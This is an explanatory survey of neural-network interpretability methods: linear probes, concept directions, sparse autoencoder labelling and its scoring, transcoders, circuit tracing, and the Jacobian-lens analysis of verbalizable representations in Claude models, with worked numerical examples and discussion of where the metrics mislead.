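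A probe's accuracy can also be misleading when the concept is rare. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) trained a linear probe to tell from a small chess network's activations whether White was in check. The probe was 95% accurate, but White was in check in only 4.7% of positions, so always answering "no" would have been 95.3% accurate. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of checks it caught with the share of its "yes" answers that were correct, was 0.09 out of 1. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples for every yes-or-no concept.

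### A concept can be present but unused

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the network may not use the concept. Freiesleben's definition of representation therefore also requires that removing the relevant part of the network changes the prediction, which a probe does not test. The tests that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapted have the same requirement.

The following example is invented. A network sorts photographs into birds and other animals, and its last layer produces an activation with two entries. The first, h₁, is +1 if there is sky in the background and −1 if there isn't, but it has the wrong sign in 5% of photographs. The second, h₂, is +1 if the animal has a beak and −1 if it doesn't. The network answers "bird" if this score is positive:

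$$\text{score} = 0.02\,h_1 + h_2$$

A probe that reads the sign of h₁ is 95% accurate at detecting sky. To ablate its direction, the researcher sets h₁ to zero.

| Activation (h₁, h₂) | Score before | Score after ablation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.02 | 1.00 | bird, both times |
| (−1, 1) | 0.98 | 1.00 | bird, both times |
| (1, −1) | −0.98 | −1.00 | other, both times |
| (−1, −1) | −1.02 | −1.00 | other, both times |

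No answer changes. If the researcher ablated h₂ instead, every score would be +0.02 or −0.02, and the network would answer "bird" whenever it detected sky.

TCAV can also mislead here, even though it uses the output. The direction for sky is (1, 0), so the sensitivity of the bird score is 0.02 for every photograph. Because the TCAV score counts only how often the sensitivity is positive, it is 1.0, the highest possible. Kim and colleagues mention that a researcher could use a measure that also accounts for the size of the sensitivity.

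Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Freiesleben and König claim, citing several studies, that cutting a neuron that "represents" wings in a bird classifier changes the classifier's predictions only slightly or not at all. In AlphaZero, probes could detect Stockfish's score for material imbalance in the early blocks but could not recover it from the last block. The score also got almost no weight in the formula for AlphaZero's evaluation, though the network might still use it as an intermediate step.

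Ablating a direction may change little even when the concept matters, because the network may store the same information along another direction. The 2021 version of the AlphaZero paper points out that changing the input instead can alter more than one concept. If a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so nobody can change "the queen can be captured" without also changing "the king is in check". Editing the activations avoids this problem, but it may create activations that no real chess position would produce, and the network's output for those may mean little.

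### The examples define the concept

As with the orange basketballs, the choice of example pictures can change what a direction stands for. Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the ties and suits that CEOs wear. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations of the same network can change with the researcher's choice of labelled images. Someone could also manipulate the explanations by altering the images. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) did this with the images used for network dissection, leaving the network unchanged. The labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials changed every time, though those for colours and textures were harder to change.

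Chess concepts are defined by formulas, so unrepresentative pictures aren't a problem. But somebody still has to choose the formula, and another chess program, or even another version of Stockfish, would score threats differently. If a probe for "threats" does badly, the network may not be calculating threats at all, or it may be scoring them differently from the chosen formula.

### How much of a prediction the list recovers

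All these tests take one concept at a time. In 2020 Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score, which measures how much of a network's performance a whole list of concepts can account for. The researcher replaces each activation with its scores on the listed concepts, one number per concept. A small extra network learns to turn those numbers back into an activation, which the rest of the original network then uses to make its prediction. The completeness score compares the accuracy that survives, A_list, with the accuracy of the original network, A_full, after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

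$$\text{completeness} = \frac{A_{\text{list}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If a network sorts images into ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy, random guessing would be 10% accurate. If the network's accuracy falls to 70% when it can use only the concept scores, the completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. The remaining 0.25 could be due to features missing from the list of concepts, or to poor measurement of the listed ones.

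A high completeness score shows that a set of directions carries the information the network needs, but the names given to those directions could still be wrong. For example, in a space of 512 dimensions, 512 random directions will almost always be enough to rebuild every activation exactly, so they would have a completeness of 1 without standing for any concept.

The same problem affects concept bottleneck models, which researchers design to be readable from the start. Such a network first scores the input for each concept on a fixed list, then makes its prediction from those scores alone. Unnamed features can still affect the prediction, because the scores are usually decimals and training can hide other information in them. Researchers call this concept leakage. For example, a model might score "has wings" at 0.91 for sparrows and 0.97 for swans. Both scores are correct, since both birds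 have wings, but the last step can separate the two species by checking whether the score is above 0.94. That difference has nothing to do with wings, yet anyone reading the model's explanation would see only "has wings". Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak, but it would make the model less accurate if the model depended on the hidden information.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) builds a concept bottleneck by finding a network's features before naming them. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and names each latent with the closest entry in a large vocabulary. This method doesn't need a list of concepts to find the features, but it can only give them names from the vocabulary.

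### Where probes are the better tool

A probe is still the natural first choice for a concept that a researcher can name in advance, including the ones that safety researchers want to monitor. Probes need only labelled examples and a small classifier, with no sparse autoencoder to train first, and they tend to work better than autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review two large comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on autoencoder latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations, even when data were scarce, imbalanced or badly labelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including an ordinary linear probe and asking a language model, did better than the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues' explanation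 is that the autoencoder copies the activation imperfectly, so the copy contains less information than the original.

Peng and colleagues argue that these results don't count against the main use of autoencoders, which is to find concepts the researcher doesn't already know, because both comparisons started from a known concept. Movva and colleagues, for example, looked for what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the latents that predicted clicks, and labelled them by automated interpretation. The resulting hypotheses were confirmed more often than those from methods without an autoencoder, and human raters found them more helpful. Another study compared two versions of a language model and found that the larger was better at archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would", which few people would have thought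 to test.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge some of the argument's limits. Newer work shows better results for autoencoders on known concepts, and some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering a model's behaviour, involve known concepts anyway. For unnamed features, the difficulty is how Peng and colleagues define "unknown". They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it is the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. Surprise, for example, would count as unknown to someone who hadn't guessed that it drives clicks. They also treat a concept as something that ordinary language can describe, which lets them check an unreliable latent by going back to the headlines and marking which ones fit the description. If a latent predicts clicks but no description fits it, they can't check it this way.

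## When a feature cannot be labelled, is that due to the network or to the tools?

If no description fits a latent, the network may be using a property that people have no word for, or the labelling method may have failed to identify an ordinary property. An autoencoder can have millions of latents, too many for people to examine, so language models write nearly all the labels. Interpreting a missing label therefore requires knowing how that procedure works and where it goes wrong.

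### How a latent gets its label and its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to autoencoder latents. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model and recorded where each latent was active. They then asked another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write a short description of each latent based on 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. Labelling a million latents this way costs about $200. A language model then used each label to make predictions about other passages.

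The label scores of Cunningham and colleagues came from simulation, the method Bills and colleagues used, in which the score is the correlation between the predicted activity â and the real activity a of each token:

$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar a)(\hat a - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat a - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A bar marks an average over all tokens. Suppose the real activity on four tokens is 0, 0, 4, 0 and the prediction is 0, 0, 8, 4. The correlation is 0.87. It is below 1 because the prediction for the last token is 4 when the real activity is 0. Predicting 8 instead of 4 on the third token doesn't lower it, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

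Detection is cheaper. The scoring model, acting as a judge, reads the label and a mixture of passages and decides which ones activate the latent. If it is right about 9 of 10 active passages and 8 of 10 inactive ones, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{9}{10} + \tfrac{8}{10}\right) = 0.85$$

Guessing would give 0.5. Because the two groups are equal in size, the average of the two shares equals plain accuracy, 17 out of 20. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives plain accuracy as the formula in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders. If most passages were inactive, always answering "inactive" would be highly accurate, as with the rare checks in chess, but the average of the two shares would still be 0.5.

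A label can do well in detection without locating the right token. Paulo and colleagues therefore also use fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the label. People's ratings of 81 labels agreed best with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

### How many latents get good labels

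Papers rarely report the share of latents with good labels. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a partial count for a network that predicts protein structure. Each test question presented five stretches of protein, and the task was to pick the one that did not activate a given latent. For 61 of 141 latents from layer 20 (43%), the answers were right significantly more often than the 20% expected from guessing. The paper uses a stricter standard, counting a latent as interpretable only if at least half the answers are right. The sample excluded the rarest and the most frequent latents.

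OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported labels that scored at least 0.8 in simulation for more than 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. Paulo and colleagues later found that labels for latents score significantly higher than labels for neurons.

Most other recent figures are averages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small language model. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) reports SAEBench scores for a variant of the usual autoencoder. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recalculated scores for labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects latents and their labels.

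| Source | Network | Test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Detection | 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the text |
| *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* | Gemma-2-2B | SAEBench | 0.69 with 6,000 latents, 0.71 with 16,000 |
| Chen | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Fuzzing | 0.84 |
| Chen | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 (12 latents) | Fuzzing | 0.79 |

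The tests differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. An average also doesn't show what share of latents lack a good label. A mean of 0.69 could come from labels that are all mediocre, or from an autoencoder in which half the labels score 0.88 and the other half are no better than guessing. Even good labels for every latent would not describe the parts of the model's activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

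Studies also disagree about which layers are hardest to label. Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the first few layers and steady scores after that. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested five depths of Gemma-2-9B. Its scores peaked 30% of the way through the network and dipped at 50%. If unfamiliar concepts were the main cause of low scores, one might expect those concepts to cluster in some part of the network, but these studies don't agree on which part.

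### The same latent can score well and badly

A latent may score low because of which passages happened to be drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents several times while changing one part of the procedure, and measured consistency with a statistic that is near 1 when each latent keeps its score and near 0 when the scores are reshuffled among latents. On Pythia-160M, detection scores stayed fairly consistent when the labels were reworded (0.82) or the labelling model was changed (0.75). Drawing a new random set of passages from the same collection of text lowered consistency to 0.18 for detection and about zero for simulation. The ten best latents in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another.

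The averages barely moved, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal the problem. For a single latent, scoring it again on many new passages fixes this. If the score rises, the latent had a good label all along.

### Why a label can keep failing

OpenAI's post mentions two possible reasons why a neuron's score stays low. The neuron may represent many different concepts, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A latent's score may also stay low for several other reasons, and researchers can test for most of them.

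The simplest case is a latent that mixes familiar properties. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A labeller that saw only the passages about Socrates would leave Los Angeles out of the label. *SAGE* (2025) criticises methods that write one label in a single pass for missing such latents, and instead tests several candidate descriptions on the autoencoder and revises them. A researcher could also sort the active passages into groups and label each group separately. If "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" each predict their own group well, two familiar properties are enough to explain the latent.

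Other latents are easier to label from their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words connected with reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. To label such latents, they strengthen the latent while the model writes and describe how the text changes. They then test whether a language model assigns the label a higher probability after the altered text than after normal text. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones, so some latents that seemed impossible to label can be described in ordinary words by their effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining labels based on inputs and outputs worked best.

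Labels also depend on the choice of examples. Labels based only on the passages that activate a latent most strongly tend to be short and precise, but Paulo and colleagues found that they often fail on weaker examples. Labels based on the whole range cover more but can become too vague. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short for a latent that depends on a whole page. Some latents hardly appear in the chosen text. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, but only 1% were inactive on text closer to the autoencoder's training data. Researchers can address these problems by trying more examples, longer passages and other collections of text. Sometimes they need a different method, as they did for the line-break latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

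The labelling model may simply miss the pattern. OpenAI reported in 2023 that labels scored higher when more capable models wrote them, but that even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people. Paulo and colleagues found only a small gap between Llama 3.1 70B and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both did about as well as a person. Labellers may therefore have been near the limit of what a label can do, though Paulo and colleagues had not tuned their prompts for Claude. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes a clear labelling mistake. The three strongest passages for one latent contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the latent was active on "Stark" each time, but the label described nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A stronger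 model or a person should label the same passages before anyone concludes that the latent is at fault.

A latent can also be part of something larger, as those line-break latents were. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curved structure for temperature, with a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. Each label may be accurate for its part of the curve without describing the whole. Goodfire tests for this by grouping latents by statistical patterns in when they are active, then examining the shape each group traces. A latent that looks arbitrary alone may make sense when seen with its group.

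The last possibility is that the network uses a property that has no name. The tests above cannot detect this directly and can only rule out the other explanations.

### What every autoencoder assumes

Some of these failures come from the autoencoder's design. It can only use straight directions to represent a curve, and Goodfire found on artificial data that it can do this in several ways. It may use a separate latent for each point on the curve, or a few latents together as coordinates for the whole curve. With real networks the result was usually in between, with latents that covered regions of different sizes.

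The researcher also chooses the number of latents. Zhang and Wang point out that with too few, some concepts go missing or share a latent, and with too many, some latents duplicate each other or are never active. Nobody knows the right number for a real network in advance.

Sparse autoencoders also rely on the assumption that only a few features are present at once, but the sparsity penalty doesn't prevent them from splitting one concept by context. In Zhang and Wang's hypothetical example, several latents stand for colour, but each is active only in a particular setting, such as text with gendered language. A labeller looking at one of these latents would see the odd combination "colour plus gendered language" and might label it poorly.

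Zhang and Wang found a real pair like this in an autoencoder for Pythia-160M. One latent was active on "the" and the other mostly on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common, but the directions they add to the activation were similar. When Zhang and Wang added either direction where neither latent was normally active, the network usually became more likely to produce "aim". The two latents therefore had similar effects in different contexts, though the evidence covers only one pair and one target word.

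Across more than 600 autoencoders, Zhang and Wang also found that the latents that contribute most to the activations tend to have slightly worse labels. In their test, a judge ranks three passages by the latent's activity, using only the label. The judge got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap is small and did not appear in every design. Still, some badly labelled latents account for a large part of the activation, so they can't all be ignored as minor.

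Heap and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered those features almost perfectly, but only with enough latents and a sparsity penalty in the right range. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the practical substitute is to retrain the autoencoder with other sizes and penalties. A latent that appears at only one setting is poor evidence about the network.

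### Why good scores are not proof either

Good labels can also come from networks that have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues took Pythia models of several sizes and replaced all their weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They trained autoencoders on both the randomized and the original networks, then labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. The labels' fuzzing scores were in many cases similar for the two kinds of network, and in the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, they overlapped. In a control, the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

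A likely reason is that even a random network responds consistently to the same word. Many of its latents were active on a single token, such as "papers" or "trainers", which is easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks the spread grew in later layers, and some latents had both a wide spread and a good label. In the random networks most latents had a narrow spread at every depth. The scores alone did not reflect this difference, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. In small models the scores did separate trained from random networks to some extent.

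The scoring can also be too easy to pass without using the label. For GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia cut each stored passage to 17 tokens around the point where the latent was most active, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of active passages. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. It scored 0.979 in fuzzing, against an average of 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. When the marks on inactive passages were placed at random, the rule scored 0.880, still above the language models.

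Chen did not show that the language models had used this shortcut, or that it changed which latents looked most interpretable. But the level of the scores depended on the passages. In simulation, one commercial scoring model averaged 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on ordinary text with the peak in a random place, though the two sets also differed in other ways. When Chen shuffled the labels among the latents, the average on ordinary text was 0.013, which suggests that this model was using the labels. Shuffled labels are a useful baseline because a label that scores no better than one from another latent explains nothing about its own latent.

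A good label may also hold only for one collection of text. Chen cites *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) for the finding that explanations depend on the data that supplied the strongest examples. In a hypothetical case, a neuron that responds to lists of surnames might look like a detector for footballers in sports news and for the parties to a lawsuit in court records. Both labels would be wrong, but each would score well on its own collection and badly on the other. Someone who saw only the mismatch might think the neuron's concept was stranger than it is. Van der Ben and colleagues tested four collections and found that scores for individual latents were inconsistent even between two general collections of web text. A latent's specialty may explain a score that changes from web pages to computer code, but it is a less likely explanation when the two collections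 are so similar.

A label may predict when a neuron is active and still be wrong about its role. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

### When an unlabelled latent would be evidence

Low scores also occur in random networks, where Heap and colleagues found that labels tended to be worse for latents whose activity was spread over more tokens. Such a latent can be as hard to label as any in a trained model, even though training did not put a concept there. A latent that no one has managed to label may therefore be an accident of the autoencoder. It counts as evidence of an unfamiliar concept only if it also reappears after retraining and ablating it has a consistent effect on the output.

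The latent also needs to follow some pattern, since noise has no label either. One check is to show a judge unlabelled examples and ask it to pick out new passages where the latent is active. If the judge does much better than guessing while every label fails, the latent is consistent but we lack the words for it. If it does no better than guessing, the result is harder to interpret, because the judge may be too weak or the examples too few.

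Most published scores are averages over hundreds of latents, so they can't show whether a particular latent passed these checks. Even a latent that did pass would only be unnamed, and it might still represent something people could understand.

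## How much of a model's computation can be described in words?

A label's score measures how well a sentence predicts one latent, not how much of the network's computation the labelled latents account for. To measure that, researchers replace part of the network with a substitute and compare it with the original. The percentages they report differ widely, mostly because they are percentages of different things.

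### Two scores for a substitute

Variance explained compares the substitute x̂ with the original activation x over many inputs, where x̄ is the average activation:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a substitute that always gives the average. This score weights each direction by how much it varies, whether or not the rest of the network uses that direction. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first always +10 or −10 and the second always +1 or −1, with both signs equally common. A substitute that copies the first entry and sets the second to zero explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, even if the second entry is the only one the later layers use.

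Loss recovered measures the effect on the output instead. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Researchers measure the loss of the original model, of the model with the substitute, and of the model with the layer's activation removed, usually by setting it to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

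If the three losses are 2.0 for the original, 2.4 with the substitute and 10.0 with the layer removed, the score is (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 7.6/8.0, or 95%. This overstates how much of the model the substitute captures, because a loss of 10.0 is what random guessing among about 22,000 tokens would give, and almost any substitute would score well against that. The increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 means that the typical probability of the right token falls from 13.5% to 9.1%, a drop of a third. Loss improves slowly as models grow, so a model whose loss is 0.4 higher can be much weaker.

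The score also depends on what the researchers remove. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Setting the whole stream to zero at one layer cuts off everything the earlier layers computed. Removing one feed-forward block, a component that processes each token position separately, raises the loss much less because the rest of the stream bypasses the block. If removing the block raised the loss only to 2.5, the same substitute, with its loss of 2.4, would recover 20% instead of 95%.

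*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a more informative comparison, with earlier saved versions of the same model. It replaced one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a block's output from its input. The loss rose to that of a version saved after only 25% of the training data. Inserting an autoencoder in the residual stream raised the loss to that of a version saved after about 10%. These figures are rough because the loss of the saved versions didn't fall steadily during training, but they measure the damage before any features were replaced with descriptions in words. Variance explained and loss recovered, like the completeness score, don't test whether any label is right.

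### What an autoencoder leaves over

The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no latents and so no labels. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that this part levels off above zero as autoencoders get more latents. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what it consists of, using autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

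Engels and colleagues first used a linear map to predict the remainder, x − x̂, from the activation x, where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the remainder, depending on the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's mistakes are partly a simple function of the activation. A similar method predicted most of the variation in the remainder's size. Large autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones. They concluded that autoencoders mostly fail to learn certain large groups of directions.

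The part of the autoencoder's error that the linear map could predict shrank as the number of latents grew, so it presumably includes ordinary features that a larger autoencoder would find. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size while the number of latents grew by orders of magnitude, provided the number active at once stayed fixed. To see whether the unpredictable part contained undiscovered features, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower in automated interpretation. These differences are modest, but both suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer features still to be found. It still matters to the model's predictions, because adding either part back to the autoencoder's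 copy reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the part's size.

A better method of choosing which latents should be active reduced the total remainder slightly and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues also suggested giving autoencoders an extra channel for information that isn't sparse. A few months later, Paulo and Belrose built something similar into their transcoder. Their "skip connection" multiplies the block's input by a matrix and adds the result to the output, which made the transcoder more accurate without lowering its latents' label scores. But information that passes through the matrix never becomes a latent and so gets no label, which means a transcoder can become more accurate without its labels covering more of the computation.

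No one knows how much of the remainder people could describe. Some of it may be familiar properties that the network stores in a form the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, such as the curve it uses to count characters.

### Running a layer on its labels

The most direct way to test the labels is to replace each latent's computed value with one predicted from its label. If the labels captured what the latents do, the model would behave almost as before.

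Paulo and Belrose tried this on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Their transcoder had 32,768 latents and allowed 32 to be active at any token. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each latent. Another, Llama 3 8B, read a label and a passage and rated from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be on the last token. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that each latent's predicted activity had the same spread of values as its real activity. They kept the 32 highest predictions, added up the corresponding directions and put the result back into the model. This took about 327 million predictions for 10,000 passages.

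When predictions based on the labels replaced all the latents, the loss matched that of a version of the model saved after 10–15% of the training data. Setting the block's output to zero increased the loss by about as much, so a predictor that ignored the labels and always answered "inactive" would have done nearly as well. Replacing only the latents with the best labels had about the same effect as zeroing the same share of latents, and replacing a random selection did worse than zeroing. The same experiment on an autoencoder gave similar results.

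The main fault was false alarms, which are inactive latents predicted to be active. Only 32 latents are active at any given token, so a predictor that is right about 99% of the inactive ones still marks more than 300 of them as active, ten times the real number. The average label was right about only around 80% of the inactive cases, which means some 6,500 false alarms at every token. The label in the previous section that scored 0.85 in detection was also right about 8 of 10 inactive passages. That looks respectable in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but in a working network the false alarms far outnumber the 32 active latents. Rescaling the predictions removed most of the false alarms, along with many correct predictions that a latent was active.

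This result is for one block of a small model, with short labels and a fairly weak reader. There is some sign that the method could improve. When the researchers rescaled the predictions using the exact spread of values for the test passages, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. They expect a larger sample to give the same benefit, but they lacked the resources to make the extra predictions. They also propose writing sharper labels by contrasting each latent with very similar ones.

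### Tracing one prompt at a time

Circuit tracing has the narrower aim of explaining how a model reached one output on one prompt. Anthropic's researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with latents from a kind of transcoder, then drew a graph of which latents influenced which others on the way to the answer. People labelled the latents and grouped those with related meanings, so the finished graph reads as a short explanation in words.

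Because the latents don't reproduce the blocks exactly, the graph also contains an error term for each layer and token position, equal to the difference between the real output and the reconstructed one. With these terms included, the graph accounts for the model's answer, but it doesn't explain where the errors come from or what they represent. The method also takes the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, as given. Engels and colleagues had already criticized circuit analysis for relying on large noise terms.

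The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the closest thing to a coverage figure for a large language model, but they chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves. The figure is also a share of prompts rather than of the model's computation, and they warned that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

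### The words a model is disposed to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) took a newer approach that starts from the model's own vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they searched several Claude models for verbalizable representations, which are internal representations that the model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does so in its current answer.

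Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. A nudge to it changes the final layer's activation at that position and at later positions t′. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. On a single prompt, it reflects what the activation happens to be doing there, so the researchers averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts to leave only the general tendency:

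$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then by W_U, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the activation, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

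In a toy version without the rescaling, activations have two entries and the vocabulary has two words. Suppose the later layers, on average, move the information in each entry to the other, so J_ℓ swaps the entries. The activation (1, 2) becomes (2, 1). If W_U reads the score for "spider" from the first entry and for "ant" from the second, the scores are 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 73% and 27%. The lens also gives every token its own direction at each layer, and here the direction for "spider" is (0, 1). An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and would put "ant" first.

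In a real model, the lens can show steps that never appear in the text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers included "spider". When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so the lens directions together can build any activation. The researchers therefore limited the J-space to activations that a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, can build with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set. They measured the size of this component in several ways.

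| Quantity | Share in the J-space |
|---|---|
| Variance of whole activations in the middle layers, beyond what random directions explain | Never above 10% |
| Variance of the vector for a concept the prompt asks about | Median of 6–7% |
| Variance of the vector for an unspoken step in a chain of reasoning | Typically 10–15% |
| Number of sparse autoencoder latents, leaving out those that drive the next token | About 15% at most |

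The vector for a concept is the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" that concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. The 6–7% of this vector that lay in the J-space had most of the effect on what the model reported. In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then tried to change its choice by swapping in part of another item's vector. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, though the researchers had scaled the two changes to the same size. When they swapped concepts in unspoken reasoning steps, the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of trials and the rest in 28%. The 28% also seems to have depended on the J-space, since it fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the swapped concept from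 re-entering the J-space.

These results are the clearest example of what variance explained fails to measure. A substitute that copied everything outside the J-space would explain over 90% of the variance in these activations but lose much of the model's ability to reason in several steps.

### What the model does without them

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ablated the J-space to find out how much depends on it. At every token position, over a band of layers, they removed the ten most active lens directions. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the damage wouldn't come simply from blocking the answer.

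With its J-space ablated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its ability to handle text. It still wrote fluently, judged whether a review was positive, recognised ungrammatical sentences, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. It did much worse at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions without options to choose from. On these tasks it fell below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. Its accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning dropped to near zero under the widest ablation. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, perhaps because the written steps made up for the missing directions.

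Whether a piece of information passes through the J-space depends on the task. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the readout during all three tasks, so seeing it there didn't show that the model was using it.

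The contrast was even sharper for counting characters. When the model only had to continue a passage and break its lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the readout. It was clearly tracking line length, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its curve, but not in a form tied to number words. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks.

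### Unspoken is not the same as unnamed

*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's short account of the work, reports that the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the activity inside the model. That figure measures what the model is disposed to say. People can name many things that the model isn't disposed to mention, so the figure doesn't show that words can describe only a tenth of what a language model does.

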